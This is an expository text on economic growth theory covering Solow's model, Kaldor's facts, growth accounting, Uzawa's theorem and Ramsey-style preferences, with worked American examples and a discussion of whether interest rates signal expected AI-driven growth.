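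## Solow's model, Kaldor's facts and balanced growth, 1956 to 1961

The CES examples assumed a tenfold increase in capital. In an actual economy, capital growth depends on how much people save and invest, and the growth theory of the 1940s seemed to show that saving would almost never make capital grow at the same rate as the workforce.

### Growth with fixed proportions

Roy Harrod in 1939 and Evsey Domar in 1946 asked when an economy can grow steadily. According to Solow's *Growth Theory and After* (1987), both concluded that the saving rate (the fraction of income saved) must equal the capital–output ratio times the growth rate of the labour force. The capital–output ratio is the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output.

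Suppose that capital is worth four years' output, that people save a tenth of their income, and that nothing wears out. Capital then grows by 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent a year. If every machine needs a fixed number of workers, jobs also grow by 2.5 percent. A labour force growing at that rate stays fully employed. If it grows by 3 percent instead, about 9 percent of workers have no machine after twenty years, and that share keeps rising. If it grows by 2 percent, workers run short and a fifth of the machines eventually stand idle. When there are idle workers, one more worker adds nothing to output, so the competitive wage is zero, but when there are idle machines, labour receives all of the output.

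Solow objected that the three numbers in the condition were determined independently. Saving depended on preferences, the labour force on demography and the capital–output ratio on technology, so steady growth would occur only by luck. He remarked that visitors from Mars who had read this literature would have expected to find capitalism in ruins. He also distrusted its implied advice that poor countries with surplus labour could double their growth rate by doubling their saving rate.

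*Solow's Harrod* (Halsmayer and Hoover, 2013) argues that the "Harrod–Domar model" of the textbooks is largely Solow's reading of Harrod. On this account, Harrod was studying medium-run fluctuations and used no production function, let alone one with fixed proportions. The textbook model is still useful as the limiting case in which σ is zero.

Nicholas Kaldor's way out was to let the saving rate adjust as income moved between wages and profits. Robert Solow and the Australian economist Trevor Swan, working independently, let the capital–output ratio adjust instead, by allowing capital and labour to replace each other. Dimand and Spencer (2008), in *Trevor Swan and the Neoclassical Growth Model*, point out that Harold Pilvin, and Solow with Paul Samuelson, had already published this idea by 1953. In 1956 Solow and Swan added a simple apparatus for finding the path of steady growth. Swan's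 article appeared ten months after Solow's, in an Australian journal, and used only the Cobb–Douglas function, although his unpublished notes were more general. Many economists now call the result just the Solow model.

### How capital accumulates

Each year people invest a fraction s of output, and a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out:

change in K = sY − δK.

Dividing by K gives capital's growth rate, s × (Y/K) − δ. (Solow measured output after replacing worn-out capital, so his own equation has no δ.)

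On the other side is labour. With labour-augmenting technology B, output is F(K, BL), and BL is called effective labour: if B doubles, each worker does the work of two. When B grows at rate g and the labour force at rate n, effective labour grows at g + n. Write k for capital per unit of effective labour, K/BL. Because of constant returns, output per unit of effective labour depends only on k, so it can be written f(k). Subtracting the growth rate of effective labour from that of capital gives

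growth rate of k = s × f(k)/k − (δ + g + n).

The term f(k)/k is output per unit of capital, Y/K. Diminishing returns make it fall as k rises. When k is low, each machine has plenty of labour to work with and produces a lot, so saving adds capital faster than effective labour grows, and k rises. When k is high, machines produce less each, saving cannot keep up with wear and the growth of effective labour, and k falls. In between is a value at which k stays put. Economists call this the steady state, and there

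K/Y = s/(δ + g + n).

This is the Harrod–Domar condition with depreciation and technological progress added. It no longer holds only by luck, because the capital–output ratio adjusts until the condition is met. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, Solow showed that wages and rents change with this ratio. If an economy starts with less capital per worker than its steady state requires, the wage rises to a limit as the economy approaches that state. If it starts with more, the wage falls, but not to zero.

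Solow worked through cases in which no steady state exists. If σ is above 1, output per unit of capital falls towards a floor as capital accumulates. When the saving rate times that floor exceeds δ + g + n, k rises for ever, and output per worker keeps growing even without technical progress. Solow's example of this used σ = 2. If σ is below 1, output per unit of capital has a ceiling instead, and k falls towards zero if the economy saves too little. Neither case can occur with Cobb–Douglas production.

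### A steady state with current American numbers

Korinek and colleagues assume an economy without AI in which output grows by 2 percent a year (1.67 percent from output per worker and 0.33 percent from the labour force), 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and capital is worth about 3.5 years' output. To keep that ratio at 3.5, capital has to grow by 2 percent a year too. Replacing worn-out capital takes 5 percent of 3.5 years' output, or 17.5 percent of a year's output. Expanding the stock by 2 percent takes another 7 percent, so investment must be 24.5 percent of output.

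The rental rate, which is what a unit of capital earns in a year before subtracting wear, is 11.5 percent. Multiplying it by the ratio of capital to annual income, 3.5, gives capital about 40 percent of income and leaves 60 percent for labour. After wear, owners earn 6.5 percent.

If people saved 20 percent of output instead and the capital-output ratio were fixed at 3.5, capital would grow by only 0.7 percent a year and unemployment would keep rising. If firms can substitute labour for capital, they use less capital per worker, the ratio gradually falls to 0.20/0.07, or about 2.9, and growth returns to 2 percent.

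With a Cobb–Douglas function in which capital's exponent is 0.4, raising the saving rate by a fifth, from 24.5 to 29.4 percent, also raises the steady-state capital–output ratio by a fifth, to 0.294/0.07 = 4.2. Output per unit of effective labour is k^0.4 and the capital–output ratio is k^0.6, so steady-state output per unit of effective labour rises by a factor of 1.2^(2/3), or about 13 percent. The gap between the actual capital–output ratio and its new steady-state level shrinks by 4.2 percent a year (0.6 × 7 percent), so closing half of it takes between 16 and 17 years.

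| Years after saving rises | Capital–output ratio | Growth of output | Output, relative to old path | Consumption, relative to old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 2.6% | 0% | −6.5% |
| 20 | 3.9 | 2.2% | +7.4% | +0.5% |
| 50 | 4.1 | 2.1% | +11.4% | +4.2% |
| Eventually | 4.2 | 2.0% | +12.9% | +5.6% |

Growth speeds up at first and then slips back to 2 percent. Each further unit of capital adds less output than the one before but wears out just as fast, so eventually all the extra saving goes into maintaining the larger stock and keeping it growing with effective labour. A country that saves more becomes permanently richer than it would have been, but only technological progress keeps output per worker growing. Consumers in this example wait about 18 years before they are better off than on the old path. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how people value consumption at different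 dates. The model leaves this out and takes the saving rate as given.

### Kaldor's facts

In the steady state of the American example, output, capital, investment and consumption grow by 2 percent a year, while output per worker and the wage grow by 1.67 percent. The capital–output ratio, the rental rate and the income shares do not change. Economists call this a balanced growth path, meaning a path on which quantities grow at constant rates and income shares stay constant.

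It became the standard against which they judge growth models largely because of a list that Kaldor published in 1961. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, quote it in full. In capitalist economies, according to Kaldor:

1. output and output per worker grow at a steady rate;
2. capital per worker keeps rising;
3. the rate of profit on capital is steady;
4. the capital–output ratio has no long-term trend;
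5. the shares of profits and wages are steady wherever investment is a steady share of output;
6. growth rates differ between countries, with fast-growing economies at 2 to 5 percent a year.

Most economists leave out the last item when they speak of the Kaldor facts. The list also contains some repetition. Capital's share is the return on capital times the capital–output ratio, so if two of these three are constant, the third must be too.

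Kaldor called these facts "stylized". His paper contained no systematic data and summarised what others had reported about the world before 1950. The Solow model reproduces the first five facts as long as technology augments labour, and Uzawa's theorem, also from 1961, shows why this condition is necessary. But when Solow discussed technical progress in his 1956 article, he left out technology's direct contribution to output growth and wrongly concluded that the capital–output ratio would rise forever. Dimand and Spencer note that the correct algebra makes it constant.

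Herrendorf and colleagues checked the list against American data from 1947 to 2017. The return on capital fluctuated around 11 percent and the capital–output ratio around 2.9, neither with much of a trend. (The ratio is lower than in Korinek and colleagues' example, and so is capital's share, at about 32 percent of corporate income.) Growth rates were less steady:

| Average annual growth per worker, United States | 1947–67 | 1967–87 | 1987–2007 | 2007–17 | Whole period |
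|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Capital | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Herrendorf and colleagues still regard constant trends as a reasonable first approximation. The approximation is loose for growth rates, since GDP per worker doubles in about 26 years at 2.7 percent but takes 63 at 1.1 percent, although the final decade includes the Great Recession. Herrendorf and colleagues show that a gradual shift of spending towards services, where productivity grows slowly, can produce such a slowdown in a model whose other ratios stay constant. In Britain the capital–output ratio has risen since 1990, mainly because houses became much more expensive.

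The constant labour share is the most doubtful of Kaldor's facts. In the American corporate sector, the share had no trend until about 1990 and has fallen since, for reasons that economists dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which measures the share differently, put it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The first-quarter figure, 53.7 percent, was also a record low at the time, according to Quartz (2026).

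Productivity shows no such break. Output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 2.1 percent since 1947. So far, growth looks ordinary in the years in which AI came into wide use, although income shares look unusual.

### The longer record

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts American growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Growth at this pace must be recent, because a quantity growing by 2 percent a year would multiply by about 160 quadrillion over two thousand years.

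Trammell and Korinek note that global growth was close to zero before the Industrial Revolution and rose to over 2 percent a year afterwards. Charles Jones and Paul Romer later drew up a new list of facts to extend Kaldor's. One fact on their list, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is that both population and output per person had been accelerating for thousands of years.

The Solow model can represent the Industrial Revolution as a rise in g from nearly zero to nearly 2 percent, but it can't explain the rise, because g is an assumption of the model. A century and a half of steady growth is good evidence that the economy has had no strong tendency to speed up under recent conditions. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a technology changed those conditions, since growth has changed pace before.

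### Growth accounting

If technology drives long-run growth, economists need some way to measure it. In 1957 Solow proposed using the prices of inputs. If inputs earn their marginal products, income shares show how much output responds to each input: with labour's share at 60 percent, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.6 percent. Growth accounting subtracts the contributions of labour and capital from the growth of output and attributes what is left to TFP:

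TFP growth = growth of Y − labour share × growth of L − capital share × growth of K.

In the American example, TFP grows by 2 − 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 2, or 1 percent a year. Technology, B, grows by 1.67 percent a year. TFP grows more slowly than B because B makes only labour more productive, and labour accounts for 60 percent of income.

Solow applied the method to the United States from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work doubled. About seven eighths of the increase was due to "technical change in the broadest sense", and only one eighth to workers having more capital. The result startled him, since he had expected capital to matter more. Warren Hogan found a calculation error in the article a year later, but the broad conclusion survived. Edward Denison, who spent decades refining the method, broke the residual into parts. Solow reports his estimates for American business output, which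 grew by 3.1 percent a year from 1929 to 1982:

| Source of growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|
| More labour, at a constant level of education | 25% |
| Better-educated workers | 16% |
| More capital | 12% |
| Better allocation, such as workers leaving farms for industry | 11% |
| Economies of scale | 11% |
| Growth of knowledge | 34% |
| Other factors, including spending on the environment | −9% |

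Solow warned that the figure for economies of scale was very insecure, and he asked readers to take only a qualitative truth and rough orders of magnitude from such numbers. TFP is a residual, so it includes whatever the statistics miss, such as improvements in workers' schooling or the quality of machines.

The method also does not show how fast output per worker would have grown without technical progress. In the American example, output per worker grows by 1.67 percent a year, and growth accounting attributes 0.67 points of this to extra capital per worker and 1 point to TFP. But in the Solow model, capital per worker keeps growing only because technology improves. If technology stopped improving, capital per worker would eventually stop growing too, and growth in output per worker would fall from 1.67 percent to zero.

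Technical progress may also depend on investment. Much new technology reaches factories only in new machines, so faster investment could bring it into use sooner. Solow built a model of this in 1958, but Denison found that it explained nothing extra. Later, Edward Wolff compared seven rich countries from 1880 to 1979 and found that TFP grew fastest where investment was fastest. Solow liked the idea that investment had spread the technology, but he conceded that fast technical progress might instead have made investment more profitable, or that some third factor might have encouraged both.

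The bookkeeping objection to Cobb and Douglas's regression applies here too. Since all income goes to either labour or capital, TFP growth equals the growth rates of the wage and the rental rate of capital, each weighted by its share of income, added together. In the American example, the wage grows by 1.67 percent and the rental rate is constant, so TFP growth is again 0.6 × 1.67 = 1 percent. Anyone with the national accounts can calculate this figure without assuming a production function. Interpreting it as technical progress requires the further assumptions that inputs earn their marginal products and that adding up very different firms introduces little error.

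TFP growth also doesn't show who gains from a new technology. With the same income shares, a 3 percent rise in TFP could mean that wages rise by 5 percent and rents don't change, or that rents rise by 7.5 percent and wages don't change. In Korinek and colleagues' model, an AI system that lowers the cost of a piece of work by a given amount adds about the same to TFP whether it helps or replaces the worker.

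## Uzawa's theorem: why balanced growth needs technology that augments labour

In the American example, all technical progress was growth in B, the productivity of labour. Technical progress can also raise A, the productivity of machines, but an economy with steady growth in A usually can't settle on a balanced growth path. Hirofumi Uzawa proved this in 1961 for any economy that has constant returns to scale and builds its capital out of its own output. Cobb–Douglas production is the one apparent exception.

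Uzawa's article was mainly about how to classify inventions. Growth economists had relied on his theorem for four decades when Jones and Scrimgeour looked for a clear statement and proof of it and could not find one, so they wrote their own in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2004). In *A New Proof of Uzawa's Steady-State Growth Theorem* (2008), they replaced it with a much shorter proof from Schlicht's *A Variant of Uzawa's Theorem* (2006).

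### The theorem and its proof

The short version makes four assumptions:

1. Output is F(K, L, t), with constant returns to scale at every date t. Technology may change the function over time in any way at all.
2. Whatever people do not consume becomes capital, so the change in K is Y − C − δK, where C is consumption.
3. The labour force grows at a constant rate n.
4. Output, consumption and capital each grow at a constant rate for ever, and consumption and investment are both positive.

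Then output and capital grow at the same rate, which can be written g + n, and along this path

Y = F(K, BL, 0), where B starts at 1 and grows at rate g.

The production function from the starting date gives the right output at every later date if each worker counts as B workers.

The first step of the proof is to show that output and capital grow at the same rate. Capital's growth rate is investment divided by K, minus δ. If that rate is constant, investment is a constant multiple of K, so it grows as fast as K. Output is the sum of consumption and investment. If one grew faster than the other, its share of output would rise, and output's growth rate would rise towards that of the faster-growing part. But output grows at a constant rate, so consumption, investment, output and capital must all grow at the same rate.

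The second step uses constant returns. After t years, output and capital are both e^((g+n)t) times their starting values. The original production function would give this output if labour had also grown by that factor. But labour has grown only by a factor of e^(nt), so each worker has to count as B = e^(gt) workers.

In the American example, output and capital double in 35 years while the labour force grows by 12 percent. With the original technology, doubling output would take twice the capital and twice the labour. Capital has doubled, so technology must enable 1.12 times the original number of workers to do the work of twice that number, which means B must rise to about 1.8.

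Schlicht points out that this argument needs no assumptions about saving behaviour or what inputs earn. But Casey and Horii (2023), in *A Generalized Uzawa Growth Theorem*, stress that the formula is guaranteed to match actual output only along the balanced path. It could be wrong if the economy left that path, and even on the path its marginal products are guaranteed to be right only if income shares are constant.

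Jones and Scrimgeour's intuition is that balanced growth needs a constant return on capital. As capital per worker keeps rising, diminishing returns would normally push that return down. It stays constant only if effective labour grows at the same rate as the capital stock.

The Cobb–Douglas exception is really a matter of labelling. The function can be rearranged as

(AK)^a × (BL)^(1−a) = K^a × (A^(a/(1−a)) × BL)^(1−a),

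so any improvement in capital can be rewritten as an improvement in labour. If a is 0.4, growth of 3 percent in A has the same effect as growth of 2 percent in B. The theorem still holds, but it no longer rules anything out.

### What happens when machines keep improving

Suppose A starts to grow by 2 percent a year in the American economy, on top of the 2 percent growth in effective labour. Balanced growth requires a constant capital–output ratio. If that ratio stayed at its starting value, a normalised CES function would give capital, whose share is initially 40 percent, a share of 0.4 × A^ρ. With σ = 0.5, this share would fall by 2 percent a year. With σ = 2, it would rise by 1 percent a year and pass 100 percent of income after 92 years, which is impossible. Neither path is balanced, because capital's share keeps changing.

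The table shows what happens instead if people go on saving 24.5 percent of output.

| σ | Output growth: at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years | Capital's share: at the start | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 4.3% | 7.7% | 40% | 59% | 84% |

With σ = 0.5, the shortage of labour limits how much better machines can add to output. Growth falls back towards 2 percent, and nearly all income eventually goes to workers. This would be clear from the income shares but hard to see in the growth rate, which falls by less than a percentage point in a century. With σ = 2, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, which is a Type I explosion. The economy settles into balanced growth only with σ = 1, at a rate of 3.3 percent.

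### Why the result is awkward

Engineers often improve machines, and there is no obvious reason why every improvement should be equivalent to having more workers. Schlicht calls steady growth "a highly singular and therefore highly improbable case". He recalls that around 1970 many theorists, himself included, gave up on growth theory because they did not want to build on this assumption.

The falling price of capital makes balanced growth even harder to explain. *Balanced Growth Despite Uzawa* (Grossman, Helpman and colleagues, 2017) reports that between 1947 and 2013 the American price of investment goods, relative to consumption goods, fell by 2.0 percent a year, and that of equipment alone by 3.8 percent. By 2013, giving up the same amount of consumption bought nearly four times as much capital as in 1947, and more than twelve times as much equipment. In the model this has the same effect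 as growth in A, because the theorem measures capital by the output used to make it. Grossman and colleagues prove that, unless σ is 1, balanced growth in the standard model requires the growth rate of A and the rate at which capital gets cheaper to add up to zero.

The size of the problem depends on the price series. Grossman and colleagues use one that adjusts heavily for quality, whereas Casey and Horii use the national accounts price indices and find a fall of only 0.80 percent a year from 1960 to 2020. Both series fall, however, and most estimates of σ are below 1, so assuming Cobb–Douglas does not easily solve the problem.

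### Inventors who follow the money

Hicks suggested in 1932 that when an input becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Several economists built models of this in the 1960s, but William Nordhaus objected that they left unclear who did the research and who paid for it. Acemoglu's *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change* (2003) gave the idea a firmer basis by modelling firms that invent for profit.

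In his model, scientists can design new goods that workers make or new goods that machines make. If n labour-intensive goods exist, each employs 1/n of the workforce, and its maker earns a markup on 1/n of the wage bill, wL. The profit from one more such good is therefore proportional to wL/n. But scientists build on earlier work, so a scientist produces new designs in proportion to n. The n's cancel, and the return to a scientist's time is proportional to wL. For goods that machines make, the return is proportional to rK, the total income of capital.

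Inventors therefore compare capital's share of national income with labour's. Suppose the returns to the two kinds of research are equal when capital earns 40 percent, and something raises its share to 50. Research on capital-intensive goods now pays better, so scientists move into it and A rises. When σ is below 1, the rise in A makes effective capital more plentiful and lowers its share back towards 40 percent. Once the shares are steady, effective capital and effective labour must grow at the same rate. Because people can accumulate capital but not workers, all the net improvement in the long run is in B. Research on capital-intensive goods continues only to replace designs that drop out of use.

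The model fits well with Acemoglu's finding that labour's share in the United States and France had no trend over about eighty years but moved a good deal over periods of ten or twenty years. In his account, A changes during those swings and stops changing afterwards. The model also implies that a tax or a change in labour-market rules may shift income shares for a while but have little effect on them in the long run.

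Li, Bental and Tang (2025), in *Comment on Acemoglu "Labor- and Capital-augmenting technical change"*, found that one of the paper's proofs treats a ratio of two integrals as the integral of a ratio, and that its argument for convergence to the balanced path is faulty. They repair the model by adding a rule for how quickly scientists change fields. They also object to the intuition behind the model. The fact that capital can accumulate and labour cannot may explain why invention leans towards labour, but it doesn't explain why the net improvement in capital should be exactly zero. Schlicht objects that this whole family of theories needs the set of possible inventions to stay the same for decades or even centuries, which he finds less plausible than simply assuming that technology augments labour.

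The falling price of equipment is a further difficulty. In Acemoglu's model, capital-augmenting progress should die out, but the price data suggest that it has gone on for more than sixty years, which is a long time for a transition.

### Education that keeps pace with machines

Grossman and colleagues accept that capital-augmenting progress continues and suggest that rising education offsets it. Schooling rose steadily for Americans born between 1876 and 1982. With σ below 1, better and cheaper machines reduce capital's share. If educated workers make more use of machines than uneducated ones do, more schooling raises demand for capital and pushes its share back up.

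Uzawa's theorem still applies if education enters the model only as a better grade of labour. Schooling and raw labour then combine into a single quantity, "human capital", so production again has only two inputs. Grossman and colleagues show that, to avoid this, an extra machine must raise the marginal product of schooling by a larger percentage than that of raw labour. This resembles the complementarity between equipment and skill that Krusell and colleagues estimated.

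In the simplest version, people divide their lives between school and work. D is the fraction they spend working, and output is

Y = F(D^a × AK, D^(−b) × BL),

where a is positive and b is greater than 1. As machines improve, schooling pays better and each generation studies longer, so D falls. The fall in D^a exactly cancels the improvement in machines. Capital's share stays at (b − 1)/(a + b − 1), and output per person grows at the growth rate of B plus (b − 1)/a times the rate of capital-augmenting progress. If capital's share is 40 percent, (b − 1)/a is two thirds. Capital-augmenting progress of 2 percent a year then adds 1.33 points to growth, exactly as in the Cobb–Douglas row of the table. This is no coincidence. Once people choose their schooling optimally, output in this model is a Cobb–Douglas function of effective capital and the technology-adjusted population, even though σ is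 below 1 for any fixed level of schooling.

The mechanism is believable, but the exact form it requires is hard to accept. D has to multiply capital and labour in just this way, and Grossman and colleagues prove that essentially no other form works. They concede that their model, like every model of balanced growth, needs knife-edge restrictions. Casey and Horii note that schooling in this model makes capital less effective at the same rate as technology makes it more effective, so on balance capital doesn't improve. They read the model as a special case of Uzawa's theorem.

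In a more realistic version, where people of different ages and schooling work side by side, capital's share rises if capital-augmenting progress slows down permanently. Grossman and colleagues calculate that a one-percentage-point slowdown, which the International Monetary Fund measured for the years after 2000, might account for much or all of the rise in capital's share in that period.

### Land and energy as a third input

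Casey and Horii drop the assumption that production has only two inputs. They estimate that about 9 percent of American income goes to land and energy. Most models count these as capital, although saving cannot produce more land. They prove that balanced growth can coexist with growth in A if capital has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 with at least one other input, which need not be labour.

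In their example, capital and natural resources R combine into a Cobb–Douglas bundle, which then combines with labour at an elasticity below 1:

Y = F((AK)^α × (A_R R)^(1−α), BL),

where A_R is the technology that augments resources. The bundle has to grow as fast as output. Capital does so already, but the supply of resources grows more slowly and holds the bundle back. Improvements in capital can make up the difference, at the rate

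growth of A = (1 − α)/α × (growth of output − growth of R − growth of A_R).

Casey and Horii put α, capital's weight in the bundle, at 0.76. Output grows by 2.95 percent a year and resources by 0.38 percent. They set the growth of A at 0.80 percent to match the price of investment goods in the national accounts. With these values, A_R grows by 0.04 percent a year.

The theory is therefore consistent with the slower of the two price series, but only barely. With the 2.0 percent annual fall in prices that Grossman and colleagues report, the same calculation would require A_R to shrink by nearly 4 percent a year. It is hard to see why technology for using land and energy would get steadily worse, so the theory probably can't account for the faster series.

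It also needs an elasticity of exactly 1. Casey and Horii cite a review of many studies that puts the long-run elasticity between capital and energy close to 1 in North America and at about 0.8 in Europe. For land, most of the evidence comes from housing, where estimates are often near 1, but housing may not be typical of the whole economy. They call the evidence inconclusive. If no input has an elasticity of 1, they suspect that the problem is the aggregate production function itself, since new kinds of equipment keep replacing old ones and a single K may not represent them all.

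Their model also explains recent history differently. Labour's share changes when the price of investment goods departs from its trend. These departures explain much of the movement in labour's share between 1960 and 2000, including its low level in the 1980s. But since 2000 labour's share has dropped while the price has stayed close to its trend, so Casey and Horii look to other causes, such as market power or trade. Grossman and colleagues' explanation relies on a slowdown in the same kind of progress, so they and Casey and Horii disagree partly about how to measure it.

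### The baseline in models of AI

Most studies of AI compare an economy with AI to one without it, and the economy without AI usually follows a balanced growth path. By Uzawa's theorem, that choice also determines where ordinary technology enters the model. In Korinek and colleagues' model, the stock of ideas augments labour in every task, which they explain makes a balanced path possible without AI. They add that letting ideas augment capital as well would change little by 2030 but would matter more over longer horizons. The σ = 0.5 row of the table has the same pattern, with capital's share falling by only 2 percentage points in the first four years but by 34 in a century.

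A balanced baseline also affects how to interpret the results. Income shares are constant in it, so any change in labour's share counts as an effect of AI. In the United States, labour's share was already falling before AI came into wide use. If it would have kept falling anyway, the comparison measures AI's effect correctly only if the other causes would have had the same effect with and without AI.

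Trammell and Korinek apply Acemoglu's argument to AI. As long as capital and labour are gross complements, labour is the bottleneck and inventors gain most by augmenting it. If AI made them gross substitutes, capital would become the more plentiful input and earn a growing share of income. Research would then shift towards improving machines, which would speed up growth and reduce labour's share further. In Acemoglu's model, the force that stabilises income shares when σ is below 1 would push them further apart when σ is above 1.

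## Utility over time: saving, interest rates and the value of growth

In Solow's model, people save the same fraction of their income whatever they expect the future to bring. News that AI will make everyone ten times richer in twenty years would not change the fraction they save. The mathematician Frank Ramsey had asked in 1928 how much a country ought to save, and in 1965 David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans separately combined his approach with Solow-style growth theory. The Ramsey–Cass–Koopmans model keeps Solow's production function and his equation for capital, but replaces the fixed saving rate with a household that plans its consumption at every date to maximize the sum of its present and future utility.

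### Utility with constant curvature

The usual utility function in this model is

u(c) = c^(1−η)/(1−η),

where c is consumption per person and η (eta) is the curvature. Marginal utility is c^(−η), so when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of one more unit falls by η percent. If consumption doubles, an extra loaf is worth half as much as before with η = 1, a quarter with η = 2 and an eighth with η = 3.

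At η = 1 the formula divides by zero. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−η) doesn't change anyone's choices, and it gives (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), which approaches ln c as η approaches 1. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

People also mark down future utility at a rate θ (theta), so the household maximises

U = u(c₀) + u(c₁)/(1+θ) + u(c₂)/(1+θ)² + …

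This has the same form as the CES function, with consumption at different dates in place of machines and workers, and 1 − η in place of ρ. The elasticity of substitution between dates is therefore 1/η. People with a high η want roughly the same consumption every year, while those with a low η will readily delay consumption for a modest reward.

### The Euler equation

If a household's plan is the best available, it can't gain by moving a little consumption from one year to the next. Giving up one unit this year costs it c₀^(−η). Invested at the interest rate r, that unit becomes 1 + r units next year, each worth c₁^(−η)/(1+θ) from today's point of view. The cost and the benefit must be equal:

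c₀^(−η) = c₁^(−η) × (1+r)/(1+θ).

Economists call this the Euler equation. In growth rates (continuously compounded) it becomes

r = θ + ηg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. Interest has to compensate savers for their impatience, and also for moving consumption to a date when they will be richer and will value it less. With θ = 1 percent and η = 2, growth of 2 percent implies an interest rate of 5 percent, growth of 10 percent implies 21 percent, and growth of 15 percent implies 31 percent.

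In the steady state, technology fixes g, as in Solow's model. The rule then fixes r, and capital accumulates until its return after wear falls to that rate. In the American example, owners earned 6.5 percent after wear and output per worker grew by 1.67 percent, so with η = 2, θ must be about 3.2 percent. Part of the 6.5 percent is a reward for risk, so this value of θ probably overstates people's impatience. The example also left open whether it is worth raising the saving rate from 24.5 to 29.4 percent of output if consumers then wait 18 years to be better off. For people with θ = 3.2 percent it is not, because their current rate is already the best for them. If θ were 1 percent, r would be 4.3 percent, capital would be worth about 4.3 years' output, and people would want to save 30 percent.

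Ramsey refused to discount the utility of later generations because he thought discounting it was indefensible. Without discounting, the sum of utility can be infinite. If consumption grows steadily, each year's discounted utility changes at the rate (1 − η)g − θ, so the sum is finite only if θ is greater than (1 − η)g. With η = 0.5 and growth of 15 percent, θ would have to exceed 7.5 percent. When the condition fails, many plans have infinite utility and the model cannot rank them. With logarithmic utility, any positive θ is enough. When η is above 1, utility approaches an upper limit as people get richer, so Ramsey could avoid discounting by adding up how far each year falls short of that limit.

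### What balanced growth requires of preferences

On a balanced growth path r and g are both constant, so η has to stay the same however rich people become. If η rose with consumption, interest rates would have to keep rising even with steady growth. The function above is the only one, apart from rescaling, with a constant η. Economists use it because a balanced growth path requires it, which is much the same reason they assume labour-augmenting technology.

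A second condition is that hours of work stay constant as wages grow. Higher wages make an extra hour more rewarding, but they also make people rich enough to want more leisure. Suppose utility is u(c) minus a separate term for the disutility of working. An extra hour then adds w × c^(−η) to utility from consumption. Since consumption grows in proportion to the wage, this benefit is proportional to w^(1−η), so the benefit and hours stay constant only if η = 1. King, Plosser and Rebelo showed in 1988 that other values of η are possible if consumption is multiplied by a function of hours, as in u = [c × v(h)]^(1−η)/(1−η), where v(h) falls as hours h rise.

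But hours have not been constant. Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, put the long-run decline in rich countries at a little under half a percent a year, and they widened the class of preferences to allow a steady fall. If the disutility of work enters utility separately from consumption and η is above 1, people work less as wages rise. Suppose η is 2 and the marginal disutility of work rises by 2 percent for every 1 percent increase in hours. Each 1 percent rise in wages then reduces hours by a quarter of a percent. Wage growth of 1.67 percent a year would reduce hours by 0.4 percent a year, close to the historical pace, while wage growth of 10 percent a year would halve them in 28 years.

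### How large is η?

Estimates of η differ widely. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that economists usually set 1/η somewhere between 0.2 and 2, which puts η between 0.5 and 5. Macroeconomists tend to choose values above 1, and specialists in asset prices values below 1. A study of mortgage borrowers by Best and co-authors (2020) implies an η of 10.

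| η | Value of an extra unit after consumption doubles | Interest rate at 2% growth | At 10% growth | At 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 2% | 6% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 25% | 5% | 21% | 31% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% | 51% | 76% |

(All rows use θ = 1 percent.)

In this utility function η also measures aversion to risk, since someone who gains little from being richer has little reason to gamble for it. More general preferences allow risk aversion to vary separately from the willingness to shift consumption over time. An estimate of η based on saving may therefore be a poor guide to how people feel about gambles, and vice versa.

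### Do interest rates reveal expected AI growth?

All the entries in the 10 and 15 percent columns are far above the rates at which governments borrow. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on an online forum that this is evidence about AI. If investors expected AI to bring explosive growth, people would want to borrow against their richer future, few would want to lend, and long-term interest rates would rise. Fear of human extinction would have the same effect, because nobody saves for a future in which they expect to be dead. An extinction risk of p a year simply adds p to the rule:

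r = θ + p + ηg.

Real (inflation-adjusted) 30- to 50-year interest rates were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. In their later paper, Chow and colleagues use logarithmic utility and a θ of 1 percent, so growth of 30 percent a year would mean an interest rate of 31 percent.

The argument depends on interest rates following expected growth, a relationship that earlier studies often failed to find. Most of those studies estimated expected inflation from past inflation and subtracted it from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields are already real, and professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecasts by 1 percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by 0.53 on average. If the rule held exactly, these numbers would be estimates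 of η, but errors in measuring expectations tend to push such estimates towards zero. The link seems real, but changes in expected growth explained at most 10 percent of the variation in changes in rates.

The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people were responding to their own risk of death, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how much a shared risk would move a national interest rate.

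Stock prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the firms that profit from AI may not be listed. Faster growth raises future dividends but also the rate r at which investors discount them. If dividends grow at rate g forever, a share is worth 1/(r − g) times its annual dividend. With θ = 1 percent and η = 2, that multiple is 33 at 2 percent growth but only 9 at 10 percent.

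The most serious difficulty, I would suggest to any reader of bond yields, lies in uncertainty, and a small calculation shows its size.

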